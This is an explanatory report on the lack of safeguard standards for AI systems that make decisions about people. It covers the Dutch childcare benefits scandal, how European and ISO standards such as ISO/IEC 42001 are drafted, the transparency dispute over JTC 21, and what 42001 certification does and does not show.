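# Missing standards for safeguards in AI systems that affect people

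## What a safeguard standard is and which kind AI lacks

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, assess benefit claims, set credit terms and support medical decisions. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, limits or corrects harm to people from such a system, for example a bias test, a human review or a right of appeal. Organisations that use AI in decisions about people mostly cannot look up what protection they must provide, as makers of helmets, toys and electrical goods can, because no widely accepted standard sets out which safeguards a given use needs or how well they must work. The gap is only partial, since the EU's Official Journal published a reference in October 2026 to the first standard that supports the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and some governments prescribe safeguards for their own use of AI.

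### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state refunds part of what parents pay for childcare, up to 96% for households on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, started using a "risk classification model" to pick out applications that might be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructed how the model worked from government papers and the findings of oversight bodies. The developers had compared correct and incorrect past applications. The model then scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, with a higher score the more it resembled the incorrect ones. The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. They suspended payment on the highest-scoring ones and passed them to a civil servant for review.

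The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) that the model had raised the score for people without Dutch citizenship from at least March 2016 to October 2018. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data. The minister conceded that nobody had properly justified using citizenship as a factor.

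Selection could have severe consequences. Officials could reclaim everything a family had received, easily tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature on a childcare contract. If a parent they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused repayment in instalments. Some families lost their homes, and the government fell over the affair in 2021. By October 2026, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, about 70,000 people had come forward as possible victims, the state had recognised 44,000 of them as wronged parents, and the budget for redress was nearing €12 billion. Amnesty International blames the harm partly on the recovery rules, which were harsh in themselves, and on the requirement that the tax authorities seize enough money to cover the cost of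 their fraud detection. The model made some families more likely than others to be subjected to those rules.

Several safeguards were missing. The tax authorities carried out no human rights impact assessment. The civil servant who reviewed a flagged application could not see why it had scored high. Parents did not know that an algorithm had picked them, and when they asked what was wrong with their papers, officials often gave no answer. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authorities in 2017 but could not make binding decisions. The data protection authority could, and parents raised concerns with it that same year, but it did not begin investigating until 2019.

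Officials did review some parents' claims, but in one respect this left those parents worse off. EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic only where no human takes a real part in the decision. On Amnesty International's reading, only the parents whose claims went through automatically had that right, not those whose claims the model sent to an official.

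### Standards, laws, guidelines and codes of practice

HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian national standards body, defines a standard as a consensus-based document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The European Union's (2024) regulation on standardisation adds that compliance with a standard "is not compulsory".

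A standard requires consensus and a recognised body, whereas any ministry, company or charity can publish an ordinary guideline on its own authority. An authority can adopt a law without consensus among experts, and everyone within the law's scope must obey it. A code of practice recommends procedures, such as how to install or maintain equipment, and under HZN's definition it may or may not be a standard.

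In practice the categories overlap, because a regulation can repeat a standard's content or refer to it. The EU does this formally through harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once a reference to a harmonised standard appears in the Official Journal, products that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts a product has to show that it falls short. The Commission has also endorsed a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Like harmonised standards, the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it does not gain the presumption.

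Standards also differ in how strict they are. *Different types of standards*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that some offer advice while others set absolute requirements for anyone who claims to comply. According to *What are standards?*, from Britain's Chartered Quality Institute (CQI), a requirements standard sets a minimum acceptable level, which may be well below best practice, and lets the organisation choose how to reach it. A safeguard standard must set requirements if it is to protect anyone, because an auditor cannot fail a company for ignoring advice.

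### Four kinds of standard

A management-system standard covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and reviews its work. BSI's *What are the seven different types of British Standards* gives the example of ISO 45001, a standard for health and safety at work that organisations of any size can use. A foundry and a law firm can both meet it because it does not specify how any particular machine must perform.

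A process standard sets requirements for carrying out an activity. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service on AI standards, gives the example of the practices that food factories follow to keep supermarket food safe to eat.

A product standard sets requirements for the product itself to establish its "fitness for purpose", a phrase used in *Types of standards* from EVS, the Estonian standards body. For instance, a bicycle helmet standard limits how much shock may reach the head when the helmet hits the ground.

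A test-method standard specifies a procedure precisely enough that different laboratories get consistent results. For example, to measure the hardness of steel, a technician can press a diamond tip into the surface with a known force and measure the dent. The method does not determine how hard the steel should be, so a knife maker and a bridge builder can both use it even if they need different hardnesses.

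These kinds of standard depend on one another. A required property is hard to enforce without an agreed way to measure it, and nobody has to act on a measurement if no result is required. A management-system standard can oblige a company to write down its own limit, but that limit may be lax. AI already has a management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, stress that it is not a technical specification for individual AI systems. AI mostly lacks the equivalent of the helmet standard, which would set a required level of performance for each safeguard and a test method to match.

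### Five questions and one employer

A complete safeguard standard would answer five questions:

1. Which uses does it cover?
2. Which safeguards does each use need?
3. How well must each safeguard work?
4. How do people test that?
5. Who checks?

The Dutch case shows why a list of safeguards is not enough. Officials were already reviewing every flagged claim, so a rule requiring that review would have changed nothing. A rule about how well the review must work could have required that officials see the reasons behind the score and that reviewers catch a set share of wrongly flagged claims in a test.

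An everyday example is an employer that receives 400 applications for a customer service job and buys a system to rank them. The supplier trained the system on records of past hiring. A recruiter reads the top 40 applications, and the other 360 applicants get a rejection.

Three parties have a stake in this. The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Each applicant is an affected person, someone about whom the system helps to decide. The software company knows the training data but not the job or the applicants. The employer knows the job and how its recruiters use the ranking, but probably little about how the software produces it. The applicants may not know that the ranking exists, and unlike someone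 who buys a helmet, they had no say in the purchase. One organisation can fill two of these roles. The Dutch tax authorities, who had their own programmers, seem to have been both provider and deployer.

It is fairly settled, at least in Europe, that a standard should cover software that filters or evaluates job applicants. The EU AI Act classifies such software as high-risk, the category to which its main requirements apply.

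There is some agreement on which safeguards the ranking system needs, though mostly on broad topics. The European Commission has asked for harmonised standards on risk management, datasets, logging, information for users (organisations such as the employer), human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, the provider's quality management, and conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that a system meets its requirements. The list does not cover telling applicants about the ranking or letting them contest it, although the Act itself gives deployers some duties to inform people.

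There is little agreement on how well each safeguard must work. Suppose half of the 400 applicants are women, and the system puts 24 men and 16 women in the top 40. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for such gaps in 1978, but there is no widely accepted AI standard for deciding whether this one is tolerable. There is also none for how many good candidates the recruiter must find at the bottom of the list before human oversight counts as working.

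Methods for testing AI systems do exist. Autischer and colleagues took a facial emotion recognition system, originally part of an art installation, through a full cycle of self-certification. They tested it for reliability and fairness, two of the six dimensions in a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. At first they could not assess fairness properly, because the datasets held too little information on race and age. They changed the data and improved the model, and the new version met the criteria on both dimensions. They concluded that the exercise could not show compliance with the AI Act, because the harmonised standards were not fully available and a catalogue cannot replace them. An employer that asked its supplier for similar tests would be in much the same position, with results but no agreed standard for judging them.

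The AI Act lets the provider of an applicant-ranking system assess its own product. The employer could also require an outside certifier to assess it, but Autischer and colleagues write that without suitable standards, certifiers "lack objective criteria for evaluation".

### Whether early standards would help

One view is that the lack of safeguard standards leaves people unprotected now, because developers get no clear instruction, certifiers have nothing to measure against, and affected people learn of a fault only after it has hurt them. Events since the Dutch scandal lend this some support. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) quoted the data protection authority's judgement that "very little has changed" since the 2020 parliamentary inquiry report. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) records that in February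 2026 the same authority was still assessing a plan it had urgently requested from the tax administration for checking the administration's selection tools. The problem extends beyond the Netherlands. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* cites local NGOs and a 2023 journalistic investigation on benefit-fraud systems in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia that appear to flag certain groups disproportionately.

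The Dutch tax authorities broke data protection law that already applied to them, so the lack of a standard cannot fully explain the failure. A standard might have given someone a concrete test to run in 2013, years before the fine, but it would not have made anyone run it.

The opposing view is that standards written too early would entrench poor practice. A committee can only agree on what its members know how to do. If nobody yet has a good measure of whether a recruiter corrects a bad ranking, the standard will probably require only that a recruiter be present, and suppliers will build to that. Revision is slow, and companies that have paid to comply have reason to resist it. The presumption of conformity would make a weak harmonised standard more harmful, because a regulator would have to prove that a compliant system was nonetheless unlawful. The Dutch case also supports this view,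 since the data protection rule treated human involvement as a substitute for an explanation and left the parents who most needed an explanation without one.

The risk of lock-in varies by question. A standard can name the uses it covers, or say who does the checking, without committing anyone to a particular technique. A required result, such as a maximum gap between groups, also leaves developers free to find better ways of reaching it, as requirements standards are meant to do. The risk is greatest when a committee cannot measure the result and prescribes a procedure instead. For those safeguards, a standard could start with a common test and a duty to publish the scores, then add a pass mark once there is enough evidence to choose one. Until then, applicants would know more about the ranking system but would still have no guaranteed minimum of protection from it.

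## How standards are written and why it takes years

Private organisations write most standards. For AI the main ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work worldwide and share a committee on AI, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, which writes the harmonised standards for the EU AI Act. All four organisations have national bodies as members, such as BSI in Britain. A company, ministry or charity that wants to influence a standard usually goes through one of these national bodies.

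### From proposal to publication

An international standard at ISO and IEC normally goes through six steps:

1. A national body or a committee proposes a new standard. Two-thirds of the committee members who vote must agree, and at least four or five members must promise to supply experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a working draft.
3. The national bodies on the committee comment, and the experts revise the draft until the committee's leaders judge that there is consensus.
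4. Every national body can vote on the result during an enquiry of 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it.
5. If the enquiry led to technical changes, the national bodies vote again, yes or no, on a final text.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

The process usually takes about three years. Consensus here requires that no important group remains firmly opposed on a point of substance. This takes more than a bare majority but does not require unanimity.

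CEN and CENELEC follow much the same process, which they explained in an annex to a letter that the European Commission sent in February 2026. Once a draft is ready, they open a public enquiry in which anyone with an interest can comment through a national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, and ratification follows. For a harmonised standard, the Commission first makes a request, and at the end it assesses the text before deciding whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

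The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, and the first citation came in October 2026, nearly three and a half years later and more than five years after JTC 21 began. That is not slow for European standards, which take six years on average by the Commission's own estimate, reported in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The AI standards were late mainly relative to the AI Act, whose original timetable left much less time than European committees usually need.

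### Who takes part, who votes and who pays

In principle, anyone can join. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) advised interested people and organisations to register with their national body and ask to take part. But only the national bodies vote, and in Europe the votes of larger countries carry more weight. Seven Commission officials have registered with JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act's implementation. They explain the law to the experts and warn them early about drafts the Commission would reject, but they do not vote or write the text.

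Experts' employers generally pay for their time and travel. A large software company can afford to send someone to meetings for several years. For a charity with a handful of staff the same commitment is a serious expense, so the EU subsidises four organisations that represent groups with less money. The European Commission reports these average annual grants, which cover all their work on standards and not only AI:

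| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 |

The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the system found that EU money offsets most of what these organisations spend on it. They still struggle with the length of the process, the way the standards bodies govern themselves, and a shortage of people who know how standards work. In JTC 21, SBS leads the working group that handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly observes.

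### Why the texts come out general

In the applicant-ranking example described earlier, a woman's chance of reaching the top 40 was two-thirds of a man's. If a committee tried to set a minimum for this ratio, a trade union might want at least 90%. A supplier whose product reaches only 70% would object, and a national delegation might worry that any figure would conflict with its own discrimination law. Each of them can hold up the draft, so the committee replaces the number with a requirement that the provider set a limit, justify it and write it down. All of them can accept this because nobody would have to change a product.

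There is some evidence that this happens in practice. In February 2025 about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act. The Commission said one of the main problems was the "level of granularity of technical requirements", but did not say whether the drafts were too vague or too detailed. Under the checklist the officials used, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and include tests that others can reproduce. Its requirements should cover the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The checklist therefore counters the pull towards process to some extent in Europe, but ordinary international standards do not face this check.

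The need for consensus can explain only part of the delay. Helmet committees also work by consensus, but they can agree on numbers because they have a shared way of measuring shock to the head and long experience of how different limits affect riders and manufacturers. AI committees often have neither, so it is hard to separate the effect of needing consensus from the effect of working on a new subject. The Commission conceded in 2025 that bringing fundamental rights into a product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge". JTC 21 also could not simply copy existing international work. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality-management requirement, partly because ISO uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, whereas the Act uses it to mean risk to people's health, safety and rights.

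The newness of AI explains why the standards are so general better than it explains why they take so long. If European standards take six years on average, across fields that include construction products and batteries, then most of the delay comes from the procedure itself.

A third possible cause of the delay is a shortage of people who know the technology, the law and how to draft standards. Such people may have been scarce even though more than 200 people had registered with JTC 21 by January 2025, and CEN and CENELEC describe the participation as the widest ever in European AI standardisation. The rescue plan of October 2025 fits this explanation, since it gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active.

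Some critics suspect that industry weakens or delays standards on purpose. Companies have motives to do so, because a vague standard costs less to follow and a missing one strengthens the case for postponing the law. They also have a motive to finish, since only a cited standard gives them the presumption of conformity. Nothing that the Commission or CEN and CENELEC have published shows deliberate obstruction, but meeting minutes are confidential and outsiders would find it hard to detect. The best-supported explanation is that committees seeking consensus settle disagreements with general wording where a field has no agreed measurements, and that much of the delay comes from the usual pace of European standards work and a shortage of skilled drafters.

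### Publishing without the formal vote

In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for the AI standards to have them ready by the end of 2026. They announced the changes in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. A draft that got a positive result in the public enquiry could be published without a formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

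Normally, a national body that spots an error during the enquiry can make its support in the formal vote depend on a correction. Under the new procedure, the error can go into the published standard. If the Commission then cites that version, the presumption of conformity covers the error until the standard is revised. Experts whose employers can free them at short notice are also more likely to join the small drafting group, and a charity with one person covering several working groups may not manage to check six drafts in quick succession.

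CEN-CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that they had consulted the subsidised stakeholder organisations, and that the enquiry stayed open to everyone. They also promised to start on the next version immediately after publication. This answers the complaint about access better than the complaint about influence, because JTC 21 no longer has to act on a comment before the standard takes effect. National bodies can still vote a draft down at the enquiry, and the Commission can still refuse to cite the resulting standard.

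In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation to speed up standards in every field. It estimates that the average time to produce a standard would fall from six years to four. According to EUbusiness, the proposal includes clearer deadlines, wider use of specifications from outside the official bodies, and interim documents that companies could rely on while a full standard is being prepared. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) also describes a planned expert centre to steer the work. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet approved the proposal.

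### The dispute over who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to find out who was writing the AI standards. There was no public list of JTC 21's members, so CEO did its own research and identified 143 participants. It told the Commission in a written question that more than half worked for companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society. CEO also objected that the committee had held a plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office.

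In its January 2025 response, the Commission accepted that industry made up the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It said that national bodies take turns choosing the venues and that a university had hosted the next plenary. Thirteen months later, however, it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025. In the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

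The two figures may count different people, so they may not contradict each other. CEO found 143 participants when the Commission could see more than 200 names on the register, so CEO missed at least 50 people, who could differ from the rest. Experts chose whether to answer the survey, and the Commission gave no response rate. The results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that outsiders cannot enter. The Commission also said it held no official statistics of its own.

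The categories also differ, which could matter more than the missing names. CEO counted consultants together with companies, while the survey had a category for independents that a self-employed consultant could reasonably have chosen. Consider a hypothetical committee of 100 with 40 company employees, 15 consultants and 45 people from universities, authorities and charities. CEO's method would make it 55% corporate, but if the consultants called themselves independent in the survey, it would be 60% non-industry. Knowing who a consultant's clients are would show which label is fairer, and CEO has asked for a rule requiring consultants to disclose their clients.

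Even an agreed headcount would not measure influence, because it would not show who wrote the disputed clauses or who came to every meeting. The minutes, together with participants' names and affiliations, would show this, but neither the minutes nor the names and affiliations are public. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants must also not reveal who said what outside the official minutes without consent.

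### Paywalls and two court rulings

Standards bodies hold the copyright in their standards and earn money by selling them. A rejected job applicant who wants to know what a standard requires of the system that ranked applicants would ordinarily have to buy a copy. Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have called this arrangement into question for harmonised standards.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began with cracks in a Dublin youth centre. The builder blamed the stone fill a supplier had sold it, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. It also held that the Commission must subject the work of such bodies to "detailed monitoring". The Commission afterwards tightened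 its reviews and moved its citations of standards to the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when the Commission refused to give two non-profit organisations copies of harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. At a March 2026 hearing of the EESC, an EU advisory body, the Commission's head of standards policy, Guillaume Roty, summarised the Court's position as requiring standards to be public, free and accessible (EESC, 2026). The regulation proposed in October 2026 would create online repositories for them.

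Free access creates a difficulty for international standards. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO standard as a European one, and if the Commission cites it, the public can read it for free, although ISO sells the same text elsewhere. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, lists free access's effect on the use of international standards among the problems that led to the revision.

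The public's right to read standards also starts late. The European Commission maintains that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. On that view, the public gets free access only after it can no longer change the text. People can see a draft during the enquiry, but not the discussions that led to it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

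On 16 July 2025, CEO complained about this gap to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEO wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, which would mean published affiliations, declarations of interest, open minutes and a balanced membership. In May, CEO had asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold the documents.

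The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she singled out the Commission's statement, in its response to CEO, that it was not responsible for the content that the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". She found this hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

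In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission changed its emphasis, now acknowledging that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting but insisting that the technical content belonged to the standards bodies. It rejected the expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, "depriving the standardisation process of much needed technical industry expertise". That is a fair objection to one part of CEO's request, but it does not apply to publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. On that part, the Commission said that somebody would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

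In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had settled access to finished standards but had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, and her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several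 suggestions for doing so. Two days later her office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

The Ombudsman did not find that the Commission had behaved improperly, but gave some support to CEO's complaint about secrecy. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and they can affect CEN and CENELEC only through the Commission. The proposed regulation may do more, because it would impose transparency duties on the standards bodies themselves.

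### Whether private bodies may decide questions of rights

An older legal debate underlies the dispute over minutes. In *Meroni* (1958) the Court of Justice held that a European institution may delegate narrow executive tasks to outside bodies, but not wide discretion over policy. Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether this limits harmonised standards. The question seldom seemed pressing for helmet standards. With AI, a committee may have to decide how unequally a system can treat men and women, and the critics think a legislature should make that choice. The European Ombudsman also wrote that CEN and CENELEC would face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. In a paper commissioned by CEO, an outside lawyer argued that standard-setting must respect the transparency and participation rights in the EU's founding treaty and its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

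Defenders of the system reply that it does not delegate policy choices. Since 1985, EU product laws have set the essential requirements and left technical detail to standards. A provider can show compliance without following the standard, the European Commission can decline to cite it, and the Parliament or a member state can object after the Commission cites it. The Commission adds that far more experts on law and fundamental rights have joined this work than is usual for product safety standards.

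The first part of that reply is weaker in practice than on paper because, as the European Ombudsman observed, following a harmonised standard can be a company's only realistic way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission can veto a standard, but by its own account it may not interfere with the technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. Where the law gives no figure, almost any figure could match it. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" instead, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so unless the finished standards proved inadequate.

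The critics' position also has a problem. When a committee cannot agree on a limit, it tends to leave the limit out of the standard. The supplier of the ranking system then decides the question of rights, without a public enquiry and with a commercial interest in the answer.

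## What ISO/IEC 42001 certification requires and what it shows

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system but lets every organisation set its own limits. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. Outside bodies can certify an organisation against it, so an employer looking for software is most likely to see it as a certificate on a supplier's website.

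### Clauses 4 to 10

The standard's main requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same structure as ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security. They follow a cycle known as plan-do-check-act:

- Plan (clauses 4 to 7): The organisation decides which activities the management system covers and who has a stake in them. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation then sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks and the effects on people, chooses controls, and provides the staff, training and documents it needs.
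- Do (clause 8): It puts the controls into operation and repeats the assessments at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes.
- Check (clause 9): It measures how well the management system works, audits itself and reports the results to top management.
- Act (clause 10): It corrects failures, looks for their causes and makes changes to stop them from recurring.

The standard's wording leaves organisations a lot of freedom. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), an Indian edition with identical text, requires an organisation's AI objectives to be measurable only "if practicable". The organisation must identify interested parties, who include anyone affected by its decisions, and find out what they require, but it decides which of those requirements its management system will address. For example, rejected job applicants are interested parties, but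 a company can leave their wish for an explanation out of the system.

### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, so most safeguards are controls. The groups cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of the system, and relations with suppliers and customers.

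Most of the 38 controls require the organisation to define and document something. The control on testing, for instance, requires it to define and document its test measures and specify criteria for using them. A few are more concrete, such as the one that requires event logs at least while the AI system is in use. No control mentions bias, fairness or human oversight by name. These topics appear in Annex B, which gives guidance on carrying out the controls. An organisation must consider that guidance but does not have to justify departing from it.

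An organisation does not have to use all 38 controls in Annex A. It decides which controls its risks call for, checks them against Annex A in case it has missed any, and adds others if necessary. It then lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding controls. One acceptable reason for excluding a control is that the organisation's own risk assessment found it unnecessary, so the choice of safeguards depends heavily on how the organisation judged its risks.

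### A ranking vendor goes through certification

Suppose the vendor of the ranking system in the hiring example has ten people working on its AI and wants a certificate. It first sets the scope, which could include all its products or only one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gained a certificate in November 2024 that covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A customer of another AWS service could not rely on it. The employer should likewise check that the vendor's certificate covers the ranking system and not just, say, a customer-support chatbot.

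The vendor then writes criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. One risk on its list might be that the system ranks women below equally qualified men. The vendor assesses how this would affect the vendor itself, individuals and society, estimates the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its criteria.

The vendor must also carry out an impact assessment, a study of how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. Here the effects would include lost job opportunities, and a foreseeable misuse would be an employer rejecting everyone below a cut-off without reading their applications. The vendor must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment, but it can decide whether to show them to anyone outside the company.

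The vendor then chooses controls, which might include testing each new version on past applications, monitoring rankings after release and setting up an address where people can report unfair results. A designated manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

The guidance on monitoring comes closest to a pass mark. It suggests that an organisation could choose the F1 score as a measure and set a value that its system should reach. The F1 score combines precision, which here is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable, with recall, the share of suitable applicants who make the shortlist:

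F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If 60 of the 400 applicants would do the job well and the top 40 include 30 of them, precision is 30/40, or 0.75, and recall is 30/60, or 0.5. The F1 score is 0.6. The product would meet its target if the vendor had set it at 0.55, but miss it at 0.65. The score also doesn't depend on who the 30 overlooked candidates are, so it would be 0.6 even if all of them were women. If a system misses its target, Annex B advises the organisation to reconsider or manage the shortfall, which need not mean withdrawing the system.

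Once all this is in place, an outside certification body audits the vendor in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system and plan the main audit. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a British certifier, describes a stage 1 visit that usually takes two days and includes a check that the chosen controls suit the risks. In stage 2, the auditors look in records and interviews for evidence that the vendor does what its documents describe. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* estimates five auditor days for a team of one to ten people who develop AI.

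The auditors then come back every year. *ISO IEC 17021 2011 Audit process* (2011), a presentation by Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, on the general rules for certifiers, sets out a three-year cycle, with surveillance audits in the first two years and a recertification audit in the third. Dhiman describes the same cycle for ISO/IEC 42001. AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025, and the auditors reported no findings.

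The auditors can withhold the certificate if the vendor has skipped an assessment, ignored its own criteria or failed to correct a known fault. But they audit the vendor's management processes and do not establish how well or fairly the software ranks people.

### Two vendors with the same certificate

Consider two vendors whose systems both give a woman 67% of a man's chance of being shortlisted, as in the earlier example. The vendors could handle this very differently and both be certified:

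| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable ratio of women's chances to men's | 90% | 60% |
| Decision at 67% | Changes the model before release | Releases the system |
| Impact assessment | Consults past applicants and publishes a summary | Relies on its own staff and keeps the results internal |
| Monitoring | Every month | Once a year |
| Reports of unfair rankings | Investigates each one and informs the employer | Collects them for an annual review |

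Each vendor has set criteria, applied them, recorded the results and obtained a manager's approval. An auditor could still challenge Vendor B if its limit clearly breaks discrimination law, because the standard requires a commitment to meet applicable legal requirements. The auditor could also challenge a risk assessment that cannot produce consistent and valid results. But where the law gives no figure, the standard gives the auditor no basis for requiring 90% rather than 60%.

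An employer can see the difference only in the documents that support the certificate, mainly the risk criteria, the impact assessment and the statement of applicability. Under the standard, information on the necessary controls must be available to interested parties "as appropriate", so the employer would be wise to request these documents before signing a contract. Applicants can't demand them this way because they have no contract.

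An organisation can satisfy a requirement well or barely and get the same audit result, as *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) shows. The researchers broke clauses 4 to 10 down into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented company that runs an autonomous fleet. They then rated the maturity of each practice, for example whether the company carried it out consistently, monitored it and improved it. Of the audit results, 89.9% conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of those reached the category that the researchers called high assurance. Under other definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. These figures cannot show how common weak practices are among real certificate holders, because the researchers made up the company and designed the scale.

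### Certifiers and the number of certificates

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certification bodies do this, and the organisations they audit pay them, so they have a commercial reason not to be too strict. National accreditation bodies assess whether certifiers are competent and impartial.

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for these certifiers. According to ISO (2025), it supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It covers impartiality, auditors' knowledge and experience, and the time an audit should take. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the competence criteria to the newness of this certification market. The standard also bars certifiers from consulting. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from an Indian accreditation body, quotes a clause that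 forbids them to give a client company-specific advice or recommend specific solutions for its AI systems.

These rules should make two certifiers more likely to treat the same vendor alike. But an auditor cannot use them to decide between Vendor A's limit and Vendor B's, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit.

The market for certificates is growing, but its size is unclear. In 2025 UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, said that seven certifiers were close to completing its pilot programme for ISO/IEC 42001 and that 12 more were working on applications. The pilot has since ended. In March 2026 BSI (2026) announced that it was the first certifier accredited by all three of the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies.

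There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's annual figures, lists 16 management standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. It gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and 1,474,118 for ISO 9001. Even these totals need some caution, because the ISO 9001 figure rose 76% from 837,978 a year earlier. For such an established standard, that rise probably comes more from changes in reporting than from new certificates.

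### The companion standards

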